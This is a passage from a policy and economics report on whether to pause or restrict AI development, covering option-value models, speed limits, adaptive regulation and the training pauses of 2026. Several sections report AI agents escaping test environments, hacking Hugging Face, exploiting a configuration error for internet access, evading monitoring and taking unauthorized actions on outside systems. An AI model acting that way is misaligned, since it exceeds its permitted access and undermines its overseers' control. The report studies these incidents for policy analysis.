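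Loss of human control also varies widely in severity. Four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during test sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and the company found no evidence that they had tried to evade human oversight. Such incidents are serious but limited. In the extreme case, a system spreads beyond its owner's reach and resists shutdown, and there may be nobody left who can decide what to do next.

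### What restraint loses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. A delay is irreversible for a patient who dies before the cure arrives, but society's loss stops growing when the restriction ends. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay leads to 100,000 deaths and a ten-year delay to a million. A government that plans a ten-year delay but ends it after one year still prevents the other 900,000 deaths. In Pindyck's example, by contrast, the government pays the whole cost on the day it acts.

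A pause in training may also delay a cure by less time than the pause lasts, since researchers can keep using existing models and clinical trials take years anyway.

Delaying AI could reduce income temporarily or permanently. If AI raises output once, by a fixed amount, a year's delay costs a year of that extra output. If AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 3% a year, a year's delay leaves output about 1% lower at every later date unless the economy can catch up, and without that catch-up the loss persists much as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere.

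Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of the lead over China. A company can regain a lead with its next model, but this becomes harder if the leader's models are already speeding up work on their successors, because a small gap could then widen.

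Companies cannot recover money spent complying with a rule, but much of that spending recurs each year and stops when the rule ends. Some of the spending is useful even if AI proves harmless. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and those repairs should also help against ordinary hackers.

Rules can last too long. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of a road locomotive with a red flag, and Parliament did not exempt light motor vehicles from the escort until 1896. An expiry date would guard against this, but companies may not invest much in complying with a rule they expect to lapse.

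A short restriction on AI therefore has a larger share of recoverable costs than a long one, and in Pindyck's model a larger share strengthens the case for acting early.

### Two meanings of "wait"

Both sides of the debate about AI use the option-value argument. Rinehart (2025) applies it to legislation in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more, much as a firm can postpone an investment. Rinehart adds that American regulators already have consumer protection law, the power to order recalls, and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Supporters of a pause apply the same reasoning to development. They say that companies should wait before training the most powerful systems, because the changes from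 powerful AI will probably be irreversible and researchers are still learning.

Each side thinks its preferred default keeps options open. Rinehart sees passing a law as the step that is hard to reverse, while supporters of a pause see building the system that way. An invented example shows why neither can win the argument by appealing to flexibility alone.

Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and two years of study will show whether it is. A harmless system is worth 10 if people can use it now and 8 if they have to wait two years. A dangerous one does harm worth 20 if its developer has published the weights, but only 1 if the developer hosts it and withdraws it once the danger is clear. The table shows the average value of each policy.

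| | Allow now | Restrict for two years, then decide | Restrict and never lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Hosted model | 7.8 | 6.4 | 0 |

With these numbers, Rinehart's advice is right for the hosted model. It is wrong for the published model if legislators can be trusted to lift the restriction when the news is good. If they would never lift it, allowing publication is better (4 against 0) unless the possible harm exceeds 40. The example also assumes that researchers learn the same amount whether or not the public is using the system, which may not be true.

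Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection only helps if somebody can still act on the warning, and developers cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. He also acknowledges that an undecided regulator creates uncertainty for companies that use AI, so waiting to legislate also has a downside.

Critics of a pause in AI development point out that the argument for waiting might also have justified delaying the industrial revolution. One reply is that nobody in 1780 could have used the extra time to learn much about what industry would do. That is fair, but supporters of a pause then have to say what researchers would learn during one and who would act on it.

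Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as a set of options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Unlike Rinehart, they conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential. They want governments to monitor the results and reopen decisions as evidence arrives. Their conclusion differs from his mainly because they give more weight to the harm, and option theory cannot determine how much weight it should get.

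*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives a more explicit way to choose, which is to compare the expected loss from wrongly blocking an AI system with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the ratio of the first to the second is low enough, the regulator should block the system, and if it is high enough, allow it. In between, the regulator should "wait and monitor", for example through a regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale. This is a third meaning of waiting, in which some people do use the system. The middle range depends on having evidence that can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. For a public that trusts none of the evidence, the range disappears, and the answer depends only on which mistake looks worse.

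Kaivanto stresses that estimating the costs requires naming a specific intervention. Bans on publishing weights and on training large models both count as "restraint", but the consequences of a mistake differ greatly between them. Strong versions of the precautionary principle and of its rival, the innovation principle, replace this estimate with a default. The first requires developers to prove that a system is safe, and the second lets them proceed until somebody shows serious harm.

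### Are data centres more like scrubbers or coal plants?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of that went to chips and server sites, according to the Financial Times, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

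In climate policy, the risk of sinking money into abatement equipment, such as scrubbers, was a reason to wait, while the risk of sinking it into fossil fuel infrastructure was a reason to restrain construction early. Data centres mostly resemble fossil fuel infrastructure, because companies build them for the activity that a strict policy would limit and would lose money if the policy came after construction. If the harm turns out to be small, a scrubber is wasted, but a data centre is more valuable than ever. The closest AI equivalent to a scrubber is spending on equipment that companies need only because of the risk, such as part of the cost of the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models.

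AI chips are easier to repurpose than coal plants. A coal plant can do little except burn coal, but owners can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one, or test a model for safety. A limit on training the most powerful models would therefore strand only part of a data centre. A limit on all large-scale use of AI would strand much more, because few other activities need that many AI chips.

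Chips also have much shorter lives than power plants. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. These are accounting estimates, and the opposite changes suggest that nobody knows the true figure very well. A chip can also keep working long after its owner would rather use the electricity for a newer one.

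Even so, chips lose their value much faster than a coal plant does. If owners write off equipment in equal yearly amounts, a chip with a five-year life keeps 40% of its value after three years, while a plant with a 40-year life keeps 92.5%. A government that gave five years' notice of a ban would therefore strand almost none of the chips already installed, but nearly all of a new coal plant. The buildings, grid connections and power stations that serve a data centre last much longer than its chips, though many of them could serve other customers.

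A restriction that slowed the supply of better chips could even make existing chips more valuable, because owners would have less reason to replace them. Coach fares rose for the same reason in Baldwin and colleagues' example.

The lock-in from data centres is therefore probably more financial and political than physical. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Alphabet and Meta have announced plans to raise a combined $180 billion by selling securities. Investors who have financed chips on that scale are likely to oppose a policy that would leave the chips idle.

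### The training pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how easily a company can stop and restart. The first followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs resumed first, while the largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In a post that month, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

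In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again, this time of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

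The quick restart shows that the pause was reversible, but it is much weaker evidence that resuming was safe. On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One would have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

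Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning and its external security tests after its models had entered outside systems. The company had previously said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules, as Mills and Sabin point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It resumed the external tests after about a month, with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

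A longer delay was still under way at the beginning of December. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted this and that the company mainly wanted time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic's stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month for similar reasons, and this may be the same delay.

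These delays left much less equipment idle than their length suggests. Even a chip that did nothing for six weeks would lose only about 2% of a five-year life, and a company that pauses one kind of training can use its chips for something else and keep selling its existing models. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, uses this last point to criticize Anthropic's statement in June that the world should have the option to pause, arguing that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue. In its filing, however, Anthropic warns investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

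All these pauses were voluntary and partial, and the longest that has ended lasted only weeks. The executives who ordered them could also end them, and their staff and chips were still in place, like the workers and boilers at the Campbell coal plant. A pause of several years under a law or treaty could be harder to reverse, because research teams might break up and investors might leave. The pauses also don't show whether a company would stop for good if its research went badly.

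Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe development is possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic would recognise when to stop. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included all relevant parties. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states but leave the other two.

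Amodei's proposal for a waiting period is easier to assess because it specifies the default, the step that might be hard to reverse and the date when the restriction ends. A company could not use a much more capable model in research on making future models more capable until 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, with an exception for security and safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the proposal as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A two-week wait is a small sacrifice, but it will be useful only if testers can find a serious problem in that time and the company is then willing to extend the wait.

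## Learning about AI by waiting and by using it

Whether delaying AI deployment produces useful information depends on how people learn about the technology. In learning by waiting, people find out more as time passes, even if nobody expands use of the technology. In learning by doing, they find out about its harms and benefits only by developing or deploying it. Postponing deployment allows learning by waiting but holds back learning by doing.

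Even learning by waiting takes work. OpenAI's 11-day pause would have revealed very little if the company had not tested its systems.

### When time brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a case where learning comes only from waiting. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster reveals the flaw at a random date, and every sector that cannot switch back suffers damage from then on. One of their examples is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

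The damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, because the abilities that make a system useful also make its misuse more harmful. For example, a system that writes better text also writes more convincing disinformation.

Let μ be the probability that the flaw exists, and λ the yearly chance of the disaster if it does. Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

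In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. Without a disaster, μ falls to about 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

A government that wants the best average outcome should let a sector switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

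Here Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The damage is δ times the sector's new output, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket gives the present value of the loss if the sector gets stuck.

In the slower-growth version of the example, a sector where the damage would be three times its output has a 0.5% yearly chance of getting stuck at first, but the loss would be worth 193 years of current output. The expected loss is therefore 96% of a year's output, every year, while the new technology is not yet better than the old one. By year 35, μ has fallen to about 4% and the new technology is 23% more productive, so the sector should switch to it.

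Adoption speeds up because the damage a government can tolerate rises roughly in proportion to 1/μ. With these numbers, 1/μ equals 1 + 4e^(0.05t), which rises by 0.2 in the first year but by 1.4 in the fortieth. Each further year without a disaster therefore makes the technology acceptable in more additional sectors than the previous year did.

| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
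|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. The other dates follow from their formula.

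The faster-growing technology starts spreading earlier but should take longer to reach every sector. At a 4% discount rate, harm that grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and if it grows by 3.8% the multiple is 500. A few years' delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. This result depends heavily on the harm lasting forever. If people could repair it after 20 years, the multiples would be about 17 and 20, and the reason to be more careful with the faster technology would almost disappear.

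The slow start also depends on assuming that the two technologies are equally productive in year zero. If the new one were already 50% more productive and improved by 2.6% a year, 12% of sectors should switch at once and all of them by year 29. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the shape of the curve.

Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. For example, disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform even when it is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

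### When only use brings the information

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster reveals the flaw on the same schedule even if no sector has adopted the technology, an assumption they chose mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the conclusions depend on it. He assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

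In an invented example, using AI everywhere is worth 1 per period, but it also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn anything | Use reveals harm, adoption is reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
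| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the chance that AI is harmful is 26%, AI does slightly more harm than good on average, so nobody should adopt it unless they can learn from doing so. If adoption is reversible, a period of full use has an expected loss of 0.04 but reveals whether AI is harmful, and there is a 74% chance of then getting a second period worth 1. If adoption is irreversible, the government should let just under half of the economy adopt AI, because that limits the permanent damage while still giving a fair chance of discovering whether AI is harmful. If the chance of harm is 20%, the government expects AI to do more good than harm, but irreversibility makes it hold back. At 30%, an irreversible trial is no longer worth the risk.

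The case for fast adoption is therefore strongest when people can undo the adoption, but it also requires the harm to be moderate. With damage of 100 instead of 4, a full reversible trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1.9%.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm without use in the market. He thinks it works where behaviour in a test carries over to real use, as it often does for medicines and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. In schools, AI may lower students' motivation and make their work harder to assess, but it may eventually give them personal teaching. A short trial would probably miss that benefit.

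Security tests of AI models are closer to lab learning, but they can do damage outside the lab. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them.

### Testing, approval and liability

A trial can involve far fewer people than Gans's model suggests if the first users provide most of the information. It would then resemble flooding the small side valley before building the dam. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a test with n users produces useful information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to make this certain and α is less than 1. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance.

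*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) also advises companies to try AI early but delay full deployment. In its model, a company can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. A company that runs a pilot learns how well AI suits its own work without the full cost of deployment, while one that waits learns nothing about its own organisation. But a company has little reason to design a pilot that measures harm to other people.

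Guerreiro and colleagues find that making developers pay for the harm they cause solves this problem if developers judge the risks as society does and can pay in full. But suppose a release is worth €50 million to a developer and society expects it to do €100 million of harm. If the developer expects only €10 million of harm, it will release the system despite being fully liable. Limited liability has a similar effect. A company that can lose at most €5 billion will count a 1% chance of €100 billion in damage as an expected loss of €50 million, rather than €1 billion.

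A tax paid in advance could correct for optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But the correct tax is higher for optimists, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or require a test on a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In their model, this produces the best possible outcome without anyone needing to know what developers believe. The model measures the outcome by society's beliefs and assumes that the regulator shares them, which makes this result less surprising. A regulator that was too optimistic or too fearful would set the wrong test and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

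The role of liability has also changed between versions of the paper. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, but that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers had limited liability.

The two-stage policy works only if the developer can withdraw the system. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so the regulator permits any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. This leaves out a possibility included in Gans's model, that the regulator may still learn from a small irreversible release whether to allow a larger one.

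They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a restricted release before wider deployment. A developer can therefore run such a test voluntarily. But in their model, a developer left to itself tests on more people than it should, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

### A speed limit on scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. At each date, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, through either development or deployment, and it can never scale back. The technology is either beneficial, so that more of it is better, or dangerous, so that more of it is worse. People learn which it is as the scale increases and as time passes. Some discoveries require both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people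 have used the technology for years.

In an invented example, a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A limited release is worth 1 a year if the system is safe and −3 if it is dangerous. A full release is worth 10 if the system is safe and −60 if it is dangerous. A government plans for two years, and evidence that arrives during the first year establishes whether the system is dangerous. The table shows the average value over both years.

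| First year | Time alone reveals the danger | Only use reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Limited release | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Full release | −8.0 | −8.0 |

The government should not allow a full release in the first year, whether it can learn the answer by waiting or only through use. It should allow no release if waiting is enough, and a limited release if use is necessary. If it does not know which is true, a limited release is the safer choice because it is at most 0.4 worse than the best option.

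A real regulator also has to deal with a company that knows more than the regulator does and cares less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the company to go faster. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and can stop whenever it likes. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns more.

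This policy guarantees that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. That holds whatever the company privately knows and however much less it cares about harm. No other policy has a better worst case. The proof has two steps:

- The company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Then no tax or rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.
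- If the company knows more and stops below the cap, its information must be bad enough to make it stop. Society cares more about harm than the company does, so society would want it to stop too.

In the example, a limited release in the first year guarantees an average of 7.6 if the government can learn of the danger only through use. The average rises to 8.8 if the company's own tests reveal the danger before launch and the company then releases nothing.

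The guarantee concerns an average, so it does not rule out a disaster. The proof also assumes that the company is never more cautious than society, that it knows everything the regulator knows, and that both start from the same estimate of the risk. The regulator must be able to measure the scale of the technology, calculate its own best path and enforce the cap. Measurement may be the hardest of these for AI. A cap on the number of users does little if the next training run produces a much more capable model, and better methods can undermine a cap on computing power by needing less of it. The theoretical model also has only one company, so it cannot show what happens if a rival abroad ignores the limit.

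Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives a regulator a reason to abandon it later. This is useful when nobody trusts a government to keep its promises. Another reason they give for moving slowly is that researchers may find ways to make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold when this is possible.

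Koh and Sanguanmoo are less sympathetic to the best-known call for a pause. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the proposed pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

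The absence of serious harm is weak evidence of safety. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three years without a disaster lower the probability of a hidden flaw only from 20% to about 18%. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) calls this danger "weak optimism". When nothing goes wrong, a company grows slightly more confident, just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same confidence would stop.

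Their point about what people learned from scaling is stronger, because a pause would have delayed some of those lessons. But the remark came a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight also cannot settle whether the letter was reasonable on the evidence of 2023, just as the fact that a house never burned down does not prove that its owner should not have insured it.

### One year instead of ten

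Evidence about AI may arrive much faster than evidence about the climate, which would strengthen the case for waiting to regulate. Pindyck's example assumed that the government would learn the truth after ten years. The table repeats the calculation with one year and everything else unchanged, including the policy's $2 billion cost. The one-year version is this report's illustration, not Pindyck's result or an estimate for AI. Figures are in billions of dollars.

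| | Information after ten years | Information after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now | 1.330 | 1.039 |
| Benefit of acting now | 1.243 | 0.699 |
| Advantage of waiting | 0.087 | 0.341 |

The cost of acting now falls because waiting postpones the spending by only one year. The benefit falls further, because a one-year delay adds $98 million of expected damage, compared with $824 million for a ten-year delay. Waiting is worthwhile even if clear news is unlikely. If there is no news after a year and the government adopts the policy anyway, it loses about $20 million, and a 6% chance of clear news is enough to justify that risk.

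The International Center for Law & Economics, a research institute, makes a case like Rinehart's for holding back AI rules, an approach it calls "strategic forbearance". It adds that rules written with little information often cost more than they achieve. The one-year example supports this approach when the harm during the wait is small.

A possible catastrophe changes the result. The government should act now if waiting exposes society to an expected catastrophic loss of more than $341 million during that year, about 17% of the policy's cost, and acting now would prevent it. A catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage reaches that threshold at a probability of about 0.17%. If the expected loss is smaller, the choice depends more on how good the information from waiting is likely to be. With an expected loss of $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of clear news is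 above about 33%.

A year without a catastrophe cannot show that the annual risk is below 0.17%, because even at that risk about 998 years in 1,000 would pass without one. The information that justifies waiting therefore has to come from tests or from research into how the systems work.

### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive regulation is the practical counterpart of these models. A government adopts a rule, collects evidence on how it works and revises it at planned intervals. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing.

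Planned revision makes a mistake in either direction less damaging. A government can drop a rule that proves unnecessary before companies have spent many years complying with it, and it can tighten one that proves too weak. But companies may find ways around a rule, or political opponents may use it to rally support. The paper therefore advises governments to prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

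The reviews have to be frequent enough to matter. The European Union's AI Act provides for yearly reviews of its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses and four-yearly reviews of its governance. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls both intervals "glacial" and objects that the European Commission is allowed, but not required, to propose changes when risks evolve. Reviewing a rule more often helps only if there is new evidence to consider. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes using the value of the next piece of information to decide when to stop gathering evidence.

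Adaptive regulation works poorly when harm comes before any warning sign. A review in December can restrict the next model, but it cannot undo the damage from weights that a company published in January. For extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* therefore adds scenario planning, in which officials work through possible disasters before there is any sign of them.

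A law can also specify in advance what evidence will automatically trigger a stricter rule. If the developer hosts the model, that evidence could be a failed safety test or an attempt by the model to escape monitoring, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model in time. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so they have to be tested before release.

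## Whether AI research can be redirected early and cheaply

Speed limits, trials and liability all apply to systems that companies are already building. A government could also act earlier, by trying to change what researchers work on. The 2012 climate model supports this approach for clean energy.

That argument applies to AI only if three premises hold. First, research must build on itself, so that whichever line of work is ahead tends to stay ahead. Second, safer and riskier lines must compete for the same researchers and computing power. Third, the safer line must be able to replace the riskier one, as wind power can replace coal. If all three hold, a temporary push for safer AI now avoids the need for a larger push later.

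### Preventing catastrophe and protecting workers

People who want to steer AI research have two aims. The first is to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it, and they cite low-emission energy as a precedent. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the much older example of Mo Zi's followers in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attacks on other states impractical.

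Sandbrink and colleagues list defensive, safety and substitute technologies as candidates for faster development. In AI, examples might be software that repairs security holes (defensive), a training method that makes models less deceptive (safety), and a narrow system that designs proteins but can do little else (substitute). Only the narrow system would replace a riskier technology, as a wind turbine replaces a coal plant.

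The second aim is to protect workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls for more AI that makes human skills more valuable. In one of its examples, aircraft maintenance, an AI tool could guide untrained people through each repair, or it could help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. Both tools would keep planes flying, but the first would make the mechanics' training less valuable.

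Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may choose tools that replace skilled workers even when those tools are less productive. Suppose a product earns €100 million, of which skilled workers receive €30 million because the firm cannot easily replace them. A tool that replaces them lowers the total to €97 million but cuts the wage bill to €20 million. The owners' share rises from €70 million to €77 million, so they buy the tool even though the firm produces less.

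Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering of this kind does more good where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first, but past some threshold they decline and governments should rely more on redistribution. Steering AI may therefore help workers only for a limited time.

Reducing the risk of catastrophe can conflict with keeping human work valuable. An AI system that does safety research might make catastrophe less likely while taking work away from safety researchers. A tool that makes skilled biologists more valuable could also make a few of them more dangerous.

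### Does the leading line attract more research?

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two lines of AI technology, A and B, which suit different industries. Scientists can switch freely between them, and anyone can use past inventions. Even so, if only A has advanced, more than half of the scientists work on A next, because another advance in A will sell whether or not B improves. In a market, too many scientists can also join the leading line, because each expects an average share of the reward even if one more person adds little to the chance of success.

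This supports the idea that research goes to whichever technology is already ahead, but the mechanism is weaker than in the climate model, where each invention also makes the next one in the same line bigger. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest another mechanism for AI, in which the leading companies have become good at building and selling automation software and so have a business reason to make more of it.

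The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that a temporary push would have lasting effects. It describes pro-worker AI as a different vision of how to use technology and "not a fundamentally distinct technology". For example, one AI assistant helps cleaners with disabilities do their jobs, while Amazon uses an app to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists guess that the two differ little technically. If so, a subsidy for the first would not build a separate body of knowledge that kept it ahead, and an employer could turn the assistant into a monitoring tool once the subsidy ended. Steering would then have to target how employers use AI and continue for as long as they use it.

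Safety research has more of its own literature, but it borrows heavily from research on capability, the general ability of AI systems to do useful tasks. Better models can grade answers, write code and carry out experiments for safety researchers. As with clean energy, such spillovers reduce the cost of waiting, provided no disaster happens in the meantime.

### Competition for people and chips

An engineer who spends a year studying deception in AI models cannot spend that year making a model faster, and computing time involves the same trade-off. But the share of research or computing power that goes to safety is hard to measure, because some work serves both safety and performance. Suppose a company uses 5% of its computing power to study deception and 20% to train models to follow instructions reliably. Its safety share is 5% or 25%, depending on whether the instruction training counts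 as safety work.

A subsidy may also pay for work that companies would have done anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) therefore looks at the kinds of safety research that companies are likely to do themselves. It also advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good.

Making computing power cheaper for everyone is a less precise tool. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper inputs can make competing developers either safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power. A subsidy restricted to safety work avoids part of this problem, but only if the government can tell what the chips are being used for.

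### Can safety work replace capability work?

Much safety research is more like a scrubber than a wind turbine. A method that makes a model less deceptive is useless without a model, so a customer cannot buy it as a replacement for one. The two are complements, so the result for close substitutes does not apply.

In the 2012 model, researchers move to the lagging line without a subsidy when the two lines are complements. If safety were half as advanced as capability and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, safety research would be about 26% more profitable than capability research, using the earlier value for the weight of machines.

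But that only works if customers pay for safety. They pay for a model that invents fewer facts or follows instructions better, so companies have good reason to work on those problems. Customers have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance that a model harms millions of strangers. That part of safety research is likely to need support for as long as companies build dangerous systems, just as scrubbers need a lasting policy. A temporary subsidy could help researchers invent a method, but companies might still use it only if a permanent rule required them to.

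Safety methods can also lead companies to use AI more. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 risky tasks a year, and ten of them end in a serious failure. A new safety method halves the failure rate, and the company responds by giving the model 3,000 such tasks. It now has 15 failures a year, but it also gets three times as much useful work. That is probably an improvement if each failure costs the company a refund, but it may not be if one failure could be a catastrophe.

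*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers aim to improve safety relative to general capability. A model can score better on a safety test simply because it has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that researchers who design safety tests report how closely the scores correlate with general capability. A low correlation would show that a test measures something capability research does not already provide, and a subsidy has the most to add there.

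Narrow systems could still replace general ones for some uses. A hospital that needs help reading scans does not need a model that can also write malware. But a narrow system cannot replace a general model for a customer who wants one assistant for many kinds of work, so how well narrow systems can substitute probably varies a lot by use.

### Choosing the wrong direction

A government that steers research has to decide which line is safer, often before anyone has used either. Even after one line has proved harmful, the answer can be counterintuitive. In Gans's model, each advance adds the same benefit while the harm stays the same size, so another advance can make a harmful technology worth using.

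The numbers in the table are invented. Each advance is worth 10 to an industry that the technology suits well. Line A has advanced once and is now known to do harm. Line B has not advanced yet, and there is a 30% chance that it would do equal harm.

| Harm from A | Value of A after a second advance | Expected value of B after a first advance | Line that should get more scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
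| 12 | 8 | 6.4 | A |
| 18 | 2 | 4.6 | B |
| 25 | −5 | 2.5 | B |

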